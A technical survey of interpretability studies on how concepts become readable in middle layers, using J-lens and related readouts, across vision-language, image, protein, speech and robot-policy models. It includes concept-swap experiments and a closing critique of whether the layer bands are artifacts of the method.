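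A forum post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, describes a smaller experiment of this kind on CLIP, the 24-layer encoder in LLaVA-1.5. From about encoder layer 10, the lens could pick the right word from 45 candidates once scores were averaged over patches and each word's usual score was subtracted. This is a far easier test than ranking a whole vocabulary. The lens for layer 22 read layer 8 nearly as well as layer 8's own lens did, so the information seems to be present before layer 10 in much the same format as in later layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that word directions in separately trained language and vision models approximately match after a rotation, which is some evidence that these models are organised similarly.

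### An object's name from encoder to answer

Huang and Wang followed concepts through Qwen3-VL-8B using four pictures of each of 32 kinds of object. They gave the model each picture without a question and recorded the best rank that any single-token form of the object's name reached at each layer.

The name became easier to read towards the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable through the connector. It became harder to read at the start of the decoder, then easier again in the middle band, where it was more readable than in the encoder. The figure of 89 pictures out of 128 comes from layer 32 of the 36-layer decoder, about 90 per cent of the way through, which is roughly where the middle band ends in Claude.

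The decoder probably still carries information about the object during the dip, because the picture was the only source of that information and the early layers must have passed on what the later ones used. The lens may read those early layers badly. The connector's lens comes from image positions alone, but two thirds of the weight in the decoder's lens comes from text and template tokens. If the early decoder handles image and text tokens differently, its lens would suit image tokens poorly there. Huang and Wang's results don't show whether the dip comes from a real change in the decoder or from the change in lens.

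The encoder lens can also label individual patches. In a picture of a kitchen, it labelled the fruit "banana" and "apple" at encoder layers 18 and 25. When Huang and Wang compared colour words instead, it labelled the same areas "yellow" and "red". In another picture, the label for the patches of a plant pot changed from "cup" at layer 18 to "plant" at layer 25. These maps are an easier test than the study of 128 pictures, because each patch gets the highest-ranked word from a short list chosen for that scene, provided that word ranks in the top 10,000.

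### One picture, three questions

A workspace should contain what the current task needs, not everything in view. Huang and Wang tested this with 100 photographs from the COCO dataset. For each photograph, they chose three visible objects and wrote a question about each one, identifying it by colour, position or relation to other things without naming it. They used the decoder lens at the last position before the answer.

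A layer succeeded on a scene only if the requested object's name ranked above the other two names for all three questions. If the readout didn't depend on the question, the same object would rank highest each time and the layer would always fail. The success rate was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle band. The rise was much smaller when the same questions were paired with a plain grey image, so most of the selection depends on the picture rather than on hints in the wording.

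Reading the last position makes some rise inevitable, because the model is about to name the requested object there. Several of Huang and Wang's single examples are more informative about the middle band:

- In a picture of a blue cup and a yellow book, a question about the left-hand object made "cup" more readable than "book". It also made "blue" more readable across much of the band, although the question didn't ask for a colour.
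- Telling the model to ignore the book and name the other object made "book" much less readable than a direct question did. The answer was "cup" both times. (Claude had lowered a concept in this way only when told that it was irrelevant.)
- While the model described a scene, "suitcase" was already readable after it had written "green" and then "vintage", before it reached the noun.
- Asked to list 16 objects in order, the model wrote the same seven names whether or not it had been told to skip the hammer. After "magnet", the next required word was "hammer" in one case and "camera" in the other, and the readouts in the middle band differed accordingly.

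*Encoded but Unused* points out that image tokens that come before the question can't depend on it, and the same was true of Qwen3-Omni's audio positions. When the image comes first, the model has to select relevant information at the question's tokens or after them, as the decoder retrieves information from the image.

The decoder can retrieve the wrong information even when the right information is readable. In *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes all 39 times when asked whether there was a lamp in a picture without one. At the image tokens, objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, while the absent lamp had a rank of 111. The question came before the picture, which may have made "lamp" more readable; absent objects that the question didn't mention had a rank of 430. When the question offered a choice between the lamp and an object in the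 picture, LLaVA chose correctly in 75 of 78 trials by exact match. The logit lens showed the same separation between present and absent objects, so the separation doesn't depend on the J-lens.

### From the Canadian flag to Canberra

Huang and Wang next tested whether the model uses the concepts it reads from a picture. When Qwen3-VL-8B is shown the Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, it correctly answers Ottawa. The word "Canada" doesn't appear in the flag, the question or the answer, so the country is an unspoken intermediate step, like "spider" in the question Claude was asked about legs.

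The first attempt swapped the lens coordinates of the vectors for "Canada" and "Australia". The model then answered "Australia" when asked for the country, but still answered "Ottawa" when asked for the capital. One J-lens vector was enough to change the country the model named, but not the fact it derived from the country.

Huang and Wang suggest that a model spreads a concept over more directions when it sees a picture than when it reads a word. To find these directions, they take the model's activation for the Canadian flag and subtract the average activation for other countries with the same question. An algorithm then chooses J-lens vectors one at a time to reconstruct the difference. For Canada, a set of 25 vectors includes "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple", and fragments such as ".c". "Maple" ranks 116th in the ordinary readout but has the third-largest weight in the reconstruction.

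They then run the model on the Australian flag with the same question. If P projects an activation onto the combined directions for the two countries, the edited activation is

h_new = (h_Canada − P h_Canada) + P h_Australia

This replaces the part along the chosen directions with the corresponding part from the Australian run and leaves the rest unchanged. With 25 directions per country, the capital became Canberra.

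The full test used 50 flags. Every row of the table below uses this replacement method.

| Directions replaced for each country | Country answer changes to the target | Capital answer changes to the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name only (1) | nearly always | less than half the time |
| Name, other word forms and first fragments (about 8) | nearly always | less than half the time |
| Reconstruction sets of 5 to 35 | nearly always | nearly always |

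The number of directions doesn't fully explain the difference, since five directions from the reconstruction outperformed about eight for forms of the country's name. Removing the Canada directions and adding an average Australian direction worked less well as the sets grew. Larger sets pushed "Ottawa" further down the ranking, but they also lowered "Canberra".

The replacement method is a weaker test of reasoning than a swap within one activation. In the Australian run, the model is also answering the capital question, so the later activations contain "Canberra" as well as "Australia". Huang and Wang exclude the capital's tokens when they choose directions, but J-lens vectors overlap, and directions such as "Australian" may still transfer some of the answer. Replacing the same number of random directions would show how much of the effect comes from copying part of a run that already contains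 the right answer.

The main test also edits every decoder layer, so it can't show whether the effect depends on the middle band. Huang and Wang therefore repeated it in windows of 3, 5 and 9 neighbouring layers, using 25 directions per country. Success was low when a window ended early in the decoder and rose mainly as its end moved through the middle band. For the country question, all three widths worked well at late layers. For the capital question, the wider windows still worked clearly better at late layers, perhaps because the model can restore Canada from unedited activations after an edit to only a few layers, much as Ouro did between loops.

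This supports a role for the middle band, but late edits may also bring in an answer that has already been worked out. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Making the same comparison in Qwen3-VL-8B, with country and capital directions, would help show whether the model works out the capital after the edit.

Replacing the country affects more than one kind of answer. When Huang and Wang changed Ireland to Tunisia, the model gave Tunis as the capital and TND as the currency code. Four of six such facts changed to the right Tunisian answer, but the internet domain and calling code did not. Questions that required a further step were harder. Changing Denmark to Jamaica should have changed the capital's airport code from CPH to KIN, but the model gave SIN. Across 40 questions of this kind, replacing the capital's directions along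 with the country's raised the success rate.

Smaller edits in LLaVA can preserve other details of the picture. In the forum post on hallucinations, swapping "dog" for "cat" made the model describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. The full change needed 1.25 to 1.5 times the strength of an exact swap. Swapping "car" for "plane" also added a sky that was not in the picture.

### Removing and restoring the country

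*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* also tests whether the concept directions are necessary for an answer and whether they are sufficient. Both tests start with flags for which the model names the right capital but answers incorrectly when given a grey image instead.

To test necessity, Huang and Wang replace the flag's content along the chosen directions with content from the grey-image run and check whether the answer becomes wrong. To test sufficiency, they insert the flag's content into the grey-image run and check whether the answer becomes right. With 35 directions for the country, inserting the content recovered the capital in about 85 per cent of cases, but only 15 per cent of cases passed both tests, because replacing the content usually left the original answer unchanged.

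Replacing Canada with Australia nearly always changes the answer to Canberra, but removing Canada usually still gives Ottawa. Replacement adds a conflicting concept, whereas removal leaves only the rest of the activation, outside the chosen directions, to determine the answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, that remainder is usually enough when nothing conflicts with it. The tests on Claude did not include this comparison. In those tests, the remainder had little influence while the J-space still held a different concept.

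The result is evidence against these 35 directions being a bottleneck that information about the country must pass through. The model may still use them, with another route making up for their loss, as in some of He and Wu's models. Directions for the capital passed the necessity test more often than those for the country. Inserting the capital directions into the grey-image run also recovered nearly every answer, as expected for directions that represent the answer itself.

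### Nine models and bands set by hand

Huang and Wang repeated most of these tests on three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Google's Gemma 3. In all nine models, the eventual answer became readable mainly in the middle band, and results on the three-question selection test improved there too. The models differ more in how their layers are organised.

| Measurement | Qwen3-VL | DeepSeek-VL2 | Gemma 3 |
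| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrangement of J-lens vectors | similar across early layers, then more varied | similar across early layers, then more varied | similar across most of the decoder |
| Effective dimension | rises around the start of the band | rises around the start of the band | rises near the output in 4B and 27B, stays low in 12B |
| Object names without a question | better in the band than in the encoder | weak in Small, sharp fall in the last layers of the full model | better in the band than in the encoder |
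| Sufficiency of country directions in larger models | lower | higher | higher |

Necessity fell as models got larger in all three families. Larger models generally selected the requested object more reliably, though the full DeepSeek model did no better than the Small version. Qwen models selected it more reliably than Gemma models with equally readable answers, so a model's answer can be readable even when its selection is weak.

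Huang and Wang set the boundaries of each band by hand, so agreement about where these changes happen is weaker evidence than it appears. In Qwen and DeepSeek, the arrangement and dimension of the lens vectors helped them find the start. In Gemma, these measures barely change near the expected start of the band, so they relied more on where the answer, object names and selection became readable. They placed the end where the readout approached the final prediction. Because they chose the bands partly by where readability rises, that rise isn't independent evidence for the bands, as they acknowledge.

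The arrangement of the vectors is not an artifact of the fitting data. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a broad division between early and late layers was visible with one fitting prompt, and 100 prompts gave nearly the same result as 1,000.

### Readability and selection during training

To see how a text model learns to use pictures, Huang and Wang joined CLIP to the text model Gemma-2-9B with a randomly initialised connector. They trained only the connector, for 12,000 steps, to predict captions.

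For the picture of the cup and the book, both names became more readable early in this training, but "book" ranked higher whichever object the question asked about. After 1,000 steps the two questions began to give different readings, and by the later checkpoints the right object ranked higher for each question. The evidence that readability came before reliable selection is limited to one picture with two questions.

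Gemma's layers never changed, so any specialization among them came from training on text. The connector only had to supply vectors that those layers could already use. A middle band in such a model is evidence that a band formed by training on text can also process images, but not that training on images produces one.

Results from the same checkpoints show that whole-vector similarity can be misleading. Huang and Wang compared the activation for a picture of, say, a kayak with the activation for text naming it. Throughout training, cosine similarity between the whole vectors stayed near chance at telling kayak pictures from others, while scores restricted to the J-lens directions for a kayak became much better.

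### Readable content in the decoder's first layers

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *LatentLens* that the early decoder contains many nameable concepts, whereas we would expect few if it prepares an image for the middle band. They used the latent lens, a method they developed and Sternberg and colleagues later applied to speech, to match image patches to words in nearly three million captions, such as "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

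A language model judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the patch or the picture, and it agreed substantially with human judges. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all layers, the latent lens gave a fitting word for 68 per cent of patches, compared with 24 per cent for the logit lens. In nine models that the researchers built from frozen encoders and decoders, the latent lens mostly gave a fitting word for between 60 and 85 per cent of patches, even at the decoder's input. The logit lens made fewer than 25 per cent of patches readable at the lower layers.

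When an image patch entered the decoder, its closest match was often a text activation from layer 8 or 16 rather than the first layer. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It suggests that the encoder and connector have already done processing that takes a text model several layers. If so, the start of the decoder doesn't correspond well to the early band of a text model. Qwen3-Omni is similar, because its encoder processes speech before the Thinker receives it.

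The scoring behind these percentages is lenient in some respects. A patch counts if one of its five words fits, even if that word describes something elsewhere in the picture or a related idea. The candidate words all come from captions, which tend to describe visible things. Two of the larger existing models reached only 33 to 35 per cent. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether any of the models use the content that the latent lens finds.

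In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) did test this in GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters. They attached a vision encoder from another model and trained only a connector of about 50 million parameters. In pictures of a dog on grass, the logit lens favoured "dog" over "grass" at the dog's patches only from the middle layers onward. The J-lens did so from layer 12 of 78, about 15 per cent of the way through the model.

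A bias towards one word can distort a comparison between two, so Lee and colleagues also tested "dog" against "cat" on six pictures of each animal. The J-lens readings distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer. With the logit lens, "dog" often ranked above "cat" even on patches showing a cat until about layer 45, so the early readings partly reflected a bias towards "dog".

Adding J-lens directions also changed the model's answers. Adding the "cat" direction at a dog's patches made "cat" more likely than "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests. Random directions, the unembedding's "cat" direction and the average difference between cat and dog activations each succeeded at most once. Adding the J-lens direction at the question's words instead of the patches did not have this effect, and GLM still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 tests. These results are much stronger evidence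 than a readout alone that the decoder can use a word direction at an image patch.

Lee and colleagues did not find this early readability in every model. They repeated the tests with connectors for Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and saw no comparable early content with the J-lens. Adding J-lens directions changed at most 1 of 12 answers, although the models had identified these animals correctly. GLM and the Qwen3 models differ in family, size and training, so the cause of the different results is unknown.

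GLM's image and text tokens also start far apart. The cosine between their average vectors was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the end. Lee and colleagues computed their word directions from images passed through the connector, while Huang and Wang gave text and template tokens most of the weight. That difference could explain some of the dip that Huang and Wang found at the start of Qwen3-VL-8B's decoder.

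de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, show how much the averaging can matter. They compute a Jacobian from the decoder's image input to a late layer for one fixed question, such as which word best describes an object's colour. Because the question stays the same, the average doesn't mix its effect with those of unrelated tasks. With 16 unlabelled pictures, their method read the right colour 51.2 per cent of the time for colours that the pictures had not included. Comparing the same input vectors with the model's word embeddings gave 25.5 per cent, and the model itself scored 72.1 per cent. Colour is therefore available in a simple linear form before the decoder's first layer, even when a general-purpose readout finds mostly the object's name.

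## Models that do not answer in words

The logit lens and the J-lens can name a concept only in a model that chooses between tokens, and many networks have other kinds of output. An image classifier picks one of a fixed set of classes, an image generator produces pixels, an encoder produces vectors for another program to use, and a robot policy produces movements.

A classifier is the most similar to a language model, because its last step is also multiplication by a matrix, with one row per class. If these rows replace the unembedding, the J-lens gives every class a direction at every layer, and one can read a middle layer by scoring it against the list of classes. An encoder may have no such list, in which case one can still find the directions that most affect its output, but they are unlabeled. In a robot policy, one can convert a middle layer into a movement and check whether a different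 instruction changes that movement.

### Class vectors in place of word vectors

In November 2026, Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow of University College London used the first of these approaches in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They computed J-lens vectors for 45 language, vision and multimodal models, to find out whether separately trained models arrange them in the same way. Nineteen of the models were vision transformers that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Their training used only pictures and class numbers, with no text. The vector for class c at layer ℓ is

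v_c = J_ℓᵀ w_c

where w_c is the row for that class in the final matrix. J_ℓ is the average effect of an image patch at layer ℓ on the vector that the final matrix reads. Murphy and Brostow attached the class names only afterwards, to match each class with a word. (They use "J-space" for the whole set of these vectors, while Gurnee and colleagues use it for activations that a few of the vectors can build.)

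The study started with 23 language models from five families and 1,456 words that are single tokens in all 23 models. For each pair of models from different families, it used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how the two models arrange the vectors for these words.

| Vectors compared | Average CKA |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors, first layer | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors, 60–87% depth | 0.78 |
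| Unembedding alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors at 87% depth, all layers reset to random weights | 0.57 |
| J-lens vectors with the word labels shuffled | 0.002 |

The unembedding alone scores high because separately trained models already largely agree on which words are similar. The trained layers add to that agreement. How often words occur together in text explains little of this agreement, since removing its effect lowered the late-layer score only from 0.78 to 0.72.

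Agreement climbs steadily from the first layer to a plateau that starts at about 60 per cent depth. There is no step near 38 per cent, where Claude's middle band begins, so these scores don't reveal three bands. Agreement has to fall back to 0.64 at the last layer, because the J-lens vectors there are the same as the unembedding's rows. The plateau lies within the range of Claude's middle band, but the comparison uses only the directions for words and doesn't measure which concepts are active while a model processes something. Two models could have very similar directions for "spider" without either using it as an intermediate step.

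### Carrying a word from one model to another

Two models can arrange words in the same shape but use different coordinates. For example, model A might have the vectors (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "carburettor" and (0.9, 0.4) for "puppy", while model B has (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "carburettor". A quarter turn maps A's vectors for "dog" and "carburettor" to B's, and it maps A's "puppy" to (−0.4, 0.9). If adding that vector to B's activations makes B output "puppy", the rotation also works for a word that wasn't used to find it.

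Murphy and Brostow find the best rotation from many words at once. With the centred vectors of the source model as the rows of X and those of the receiving model as the rows of Y, it is

R = U Vᵀ, where U Σ Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Yᵀ X

A rotation can't stretch anything, so it can align the two arrangements only to the extent that they already have the same shape. An unconstrained linear map can also stretch and shear, and it serves as the upper benchmark. Normalisation makes angles meaningful here. If a model's residual stream were stretched unevenly, normalisation would rescale each activation by a different amount, and no simple change to the later weights could restore the model's behaviour. This determines the angles within one model, but it doesn't explain why two models should have similar ones.

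For language models, they fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburettor", so they compared the side effects of the rotated vector on about 2,500 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. In late layers the correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for an unconstrained linear map. The often-quoted 92 per cent is the ratio of these two numbers, so it measures how well the rotation reproduces the side effects relative to the linear map. On another measure, making the intended word the top prediction, the rotation did as well as the linear map or better in 49 of 56 pairs of models.

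After language models, the next tests covered models that process or produce pictures. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gain of 3.1 nats multiplies the odds by about 20.

| Receiving model | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL image generator | draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
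| ImageNet classifiers | gain for the target class | 3.1 nats | 3.7 nats | 13.5 nats |
| Language models, with vectors from the classifiers | gain for the target word | 3.1 nats | 3.7 nats | 15.7 nats |

In the Qwen3-VL test, the experimenters subtracted the vector for one word from the vector for another, such as "dog" from "elephant", and added the result at the end of the vision encoder. When the image showed two photographs of a dog side by side, adding this vector to the patches of one half made the model report the new object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests. The vector affected more than the object's name, since in 74 per cent of cases the model also answered questions about the object's properties, such as whether it has wheels, as it would for a real picture of the new object.

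Much of this doesn't depend on the J-lens. Rotated GloVe vectors, which are built from counts of words that occur near each other, changed Qwen3-VL's answer in 51 per cent of tests and SDXL's picture in 43 per cent. With linear maps, the J-lens vectors beat the plain unembedding by only about six percentage points in Qwen3-VL.

SDXL is also a weaker example of a wordless model than it seems. Two text encoders turn a prompt such as "a photo of a wardrobe" into vectors, and a separate network produces the picture from them. Murphy and Brostow added the rotated vector to the output of the text encoders. The result shows that a text encoder and a language model arrange words similarly enough for a direction to carry over, but the experiment did not examine the layers that make the picture.

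The classifiers are the best test of whether the similarity requires training on text. All 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model gave a positive result in both directions on classes not used to fit the rotation. But the effect was only 20 to 23 per cent of what the receiver's own vector achieves, and two thirds of the gain for a class went equally to its close relatives. The right class gained more than any of its relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. The classifiers had also learned categories that people had already named, because ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings.

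Video classifiers gave a stronger result when compared with each other. Murphy and Brostow compared eight networks trained to recognise 400 human actions, such as playing the guitar, and three trained on 174 ways of handling objects. A rotation fitted on some of the actions made the receiving network choose an intended new action on 48 to 68 per cent of clips, depending on the types of network. Rotations fitted on shuffled pairs did so on at most 0.2 per cent. Agreement between the networks again rose with depth. One network, which uses only convolutions and no attention, agreed with the transformers at least as well as they agreed with each other. This kind of shared geometry is therefore not specific to transformers, so it is poor evidence for a workspace that depends on attention to broadcast its contents.

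### Encoders without a list of classes

The method failed on some encoders whose training included no classes. Murphy and Brostow took 14 of Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 image encoders, which learn from pictures alone, and trained a one-layer classifier on top of each. The encoders' activations grouped objects somewhat as language models do, with an average overlap between nearest neighbours of 0.215. The overlap for the J-lens vectors was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 from encoders with random weights. In the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn to match pictures with captions, most of the agreement came from the accompanying text encoder. The video encoder V-JEPA 2 agreed with other networks, but it used a larger classifier with four attention layers. A concept can evidently be present in the activations but have no useful J-lens vector if training never connected it to a trained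 output.

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, do without names altogether. They measure how a small change to a patch in DINOv2 changes the encoder's output, and average the squared effect over 100 pictures:

M = average of JᵀJ

The eigenvectors of M are directions in the layer, ranked by how much they affect the output. After the first of the encoder's 12 blocks, 64 of the 384 directions account for 76.5 per cent of the total effect. To test these 64 directions, Saini and colleagues measured the distance between original pictures and distorted copies along them alone. They then compared the distances with people's ratings of how bad the distortion looked. The correlation was 0.850, compared with 0.784 when all 384 directions counted equally.

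In one example, JPEG compression and coloured noise changed a picture's pixels by nearly the same amount, but people found the compression much worse. The chosen directions kept 14.3 per cent of the change that compression caused in the patch vectors and only 6.4 per cent of the change from noise. These directions reflect something about how pictures look to people, although they have no words attached. They work best after the first block, and from the third block onward the correlation is at most 0.780. This is expected for a task about fine visual detail, and it does not show where the encoder represents objects.

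### Where image transformers represent objects

Image GPT, or iGPT, is a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict a picture's pixels one after another, choosing each from 512 colours. A J-lens on it would rank colours. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) used a different method to look for objects in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. They represented each of 90,000 photographs by its average activation at a layer, found its 30 nearest neighbours and calculated what share showed the same kind of object. This share peaked at about 40 per cent depth in all three sizes of iGPT, reaching 0.15 in the smallest model and 0.35 in the largest. With 300 object classes, chance would give about 0.003.

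Valeriani and colleagues also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe how its activations vary. It rose to a peak in the early layers and then fell. In the two larger models it reached a local minimum at about 40 per cent depth, where objects were also easiest to find, then rose again towards the output. They compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short description and then rebuilds the input from it. iGPT's most abstract layers are at a similar depth to Claude's middle band. But the researchers didn't change any activations, so their study can't show that iGPT uses the object's identity to choose pixels.

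Later work suggests that this profile depends on what the last layer has to produce. According to *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026), intermediate layers also do best in AIMv1, the image model that Skean and colleagues cite, and in Toto, a video model trained in a similar way. Toto's intermediate layers were the most useful for classifying and tracking objects and for robotics. Other image models look different:

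- In the SigLIP 2 encoder, the last layer is the best one for recognising objects, at the cost of detail about individual pixels, as *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports.
- *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found colours and lines in early layers and objects in later ones. Features in the middle were the hardest for people to interpret. Some stood for things like the narrow space between two objects.
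- In a classifier studied in *From Edges to Depth* (2026), the distance of objects from the camera was easiest to recover at layers 5 to 8. After that, the layers specialised in classification and lost spatial detail.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared language and vision models by training more than 144,000 simple classifiers on their activations. The best fixed position for a classifier was at 60 per cent depth in language models and inside the final layer in vision models. So a middle peak is common when the last layer has to return to pixels or tokens, and less common when it has to supply a class or a general description.

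### Protein models

Proteins are chains built from about 20 kinds of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting missing ones. The J-lens could therefore only rank amino acids in such a model.

Valeriani and colleagues applied their neighbour test to Meta's ESM-2, using proteins that share an ancestor and have similar structures but very different sequences. Comparing amino acids one by one is not enough to recognise these relatives. The share of related neighbours rose through the early layers, stayed at about 0.8 through a long middle stretch and fell to 0.4 at the last layer. Intrinsic dimension dropped to between 5 and 7 in the same middle layers. Of all the networks here that don't use words, ESM-2 most resembles Claude, whose layers divide into a changing start, a stable middle and an end devoted to the output.

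*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 13 models and 15 tasks. The last layer was best in only 21 per cent of 186 comparisons. On tasks about a whole protein, such as its stability or its location in the cell, accuracy usually peaked before the last layer. The peaks were anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through the model, too wide a range to call a band. On tasks about individual amino acids, accuracy kept rising through almost all the layers, as it did for the models' own training task.

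They then retrained one version of ESM-2 on six of the whole-protein tasks, and the middle peak disappeared. Each layer generally did better than the one before. This is the clearest evidence that the middle peak comes from a mismatch between what a researcher is looking for and what the last layer must produce. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) also found task information strongest in the later layers of retrained protein models.

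None of these studies tests whether the models use what the middle layers contain. The closest test is in *From Words to Amino Acids*, where Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) took seven families of protein model, skipped one layer at a time at some positions in a protein, and measured how much the later layers changed at other positions. Skipping an early or middle layer usually had a large effect, and skipping a late one had little, especially in large models. In the families that don't predict amino acids strictly in order, skipping any of a group of early layers also had little effect, so the most influential layers were in between. ESM3, which also takes in a protein's structure, was an exception, and its weakest effects were mostly in the earliest layers. The experiment shows that other positions depend on computation in the middle layers. Like layer deletion in text models,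 it doesn't show whether a particular kind of content, such as information about a protein's relatives, is what matters.

### Speech encoders

Self-supervised speech encoders learn from recordings without transcripts, usually by predicting a hidden stretch of sound. They have no vocabulary of words, unlike the audio language models that answer questions in text. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) compared their layers by measuring how closely each layer's activations match the identity of the word being spoken. In some encoders, whose last layers have to return to something close to the original sound, the match is best in the intermediate layers and drops sharply near the top. In HuBERT and WavLM, which learn to predict categories derived from an intermediate layer of an earlier model, the match is best in higher layers. In Whisper, which was trained with transcripts, it improves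 all the way to the last layer. Word information peaks a couple of layers later than information about individual speech sounds.

An encoder could score well on words just by representing their sounds, since "cat" is nearly always the sounds k, a and t in that order. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) tried to separate word information from sound information. They estimated the average activation for each speech sound and subtracted it, then did the same for sequences of two and three sounds. They then trained a classifier to identify the word from a single short frame of the remaining activations.

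Before any subtraction, accuracy peaked at a little over 90 per cent, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT's 12 (75 to 83 per cent depth) and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0's 12 (58 to 67 per cent). Removing single sounds hardly changed this pattern. Removing sequences of three sounds reduced accuracy a lot at most layers, but at the best layers it stayed well above what knowing three sounds would allow. These layers therefore contain information about the word as a unit, although the classifier might be using sounds further away in the word. The result also doesn't show that the encoder represents the word's meaning.

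Huo and Dunbar also used HuBERT's ninth layer to find words in recordings without a dictionary. Subtracting the individual sounds first gave cleaner groups of matching words. Researchers can therefore use this information, but no one has tested whether HuBERT itself uses it to predict masked audio.

Speech also carries information that transcripts omit. *INSPIRE* (2026) used layers of HuBERT and WavLM to search for recordings. The speaker's identity was easiest to match in the lower to middle layers, while meaning was clearer in the intermediate to higher ones. A single "abstract" layer for speech would therefore be hard to define.

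### Robot policies and the action lens

A vision-language-action model receives camera pictures and an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", and outputs movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 are two widely used examples. Each has a vision-language model that processes the pictures and the instruction, and an action module that starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps.

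In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, GR00T and two other policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, the four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. Real robots running π0.5 and GR00T behaved similarly.

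Jiang and colleagues then looked for the instruction inside the policies with an action lens, which works like a logit lens for movements. At each layer and refinement step, they applied the policy's final action readout to the intermediate activations and compared the result with the one for the original instruction:

D = ‖a_new − a_original‖² / d

where d is the number of actions. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence generally changed the predicted movements most. Naming another visible object changed them less, and naming an object that wasn't there changed them least. The policies are therefore sensitive to language. But D gives only the size of a change, so it can't show whether the movement shifted towards the newly named object. The differences between instructions also grew mainly over the refinement steps, and they varied across layers and models, with no common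 middle band.

A simple classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T. The result is less impressive because the classifier read the activations at the positions of the instruction's own words, which include the object's name. Before π0.5 was trained on the robot tasks, its activations grouped by requested object at all four layers the researchers plotted. After training, the activations in the first layer still did so, but those in the intermediate layers grouped mostly by scene, and those in the final layer were more mixed. The requested object was therefore least prominent in the middle of the trained policy. Jiang and colleagues say that their analyses don't establish what causes the robots to pick up the wrong object.

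*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) uses activation patching to test causally which layers of π0.5 and GR00T use the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instruction, restored the original activations at one layer of the action module, and measured how far the predicted movement returned to the recorded one. In GR00T, the instruction had its effect mainly in the early layers that read from the vision-language model. By default, only every fourth layer reads the instruction's words. In π0.5, the instruction had its effect in the earliest layers and some later ones. The difference may reflect how each model's action module is connected to its vision-language model, but Wulff and Cangelosi treat this as a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways.

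Swapping words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on GR00T's movements, yet its activations hardly changed as measured by CKA. A small change in a few activation directions can evidently redirect a robot without altering the overall similarity between activations, so high CKA between two layers does not guarantee that they hold the same content that matters for behaviour.

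Some internal features control movement. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers took directions from the feed-forward layers of a robot policy's transformer and used them to change the robot's speed and the height of its movements. It also describes classifiers that recovered spatial relations between objects from OpenVLA, another robot policy, but this doesn't show that the robot acts on those relations.

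## Whether the bands come from the model or from the readout method

Every lens that reads a middle layer as words ends with the unembedding, and this partly determines what the lens shows at a model's first and last layers. At the last layer, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the J-lens must give the model's own next-token prediction. At the first layers, a single averaged matrix stands in for the whole network, and the readout may be little better than noise. Any transformer might therefore seem to have an unreadable start, a readable middle and an end devoted to output, even if its layers don't divide that way.

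The neuroscientist Erik Hoel criticised the Anthropic work in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he argues that open-weight models show no clear three-part structure when researchers run Anthropic's released code on them. That seems too strong, since Gong and colleagues could place both boundaries in five open models, although the start of the band varied from 12.5 to 42.5 per cent depth.

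Getting noise from the early layers and the next token from the late layers wouldn't by itself explain why "spider" appears in the middle layers, or why swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to 6. The objection is more about where the bands begin and end than about whether the middle layers hold unspoken concepts.

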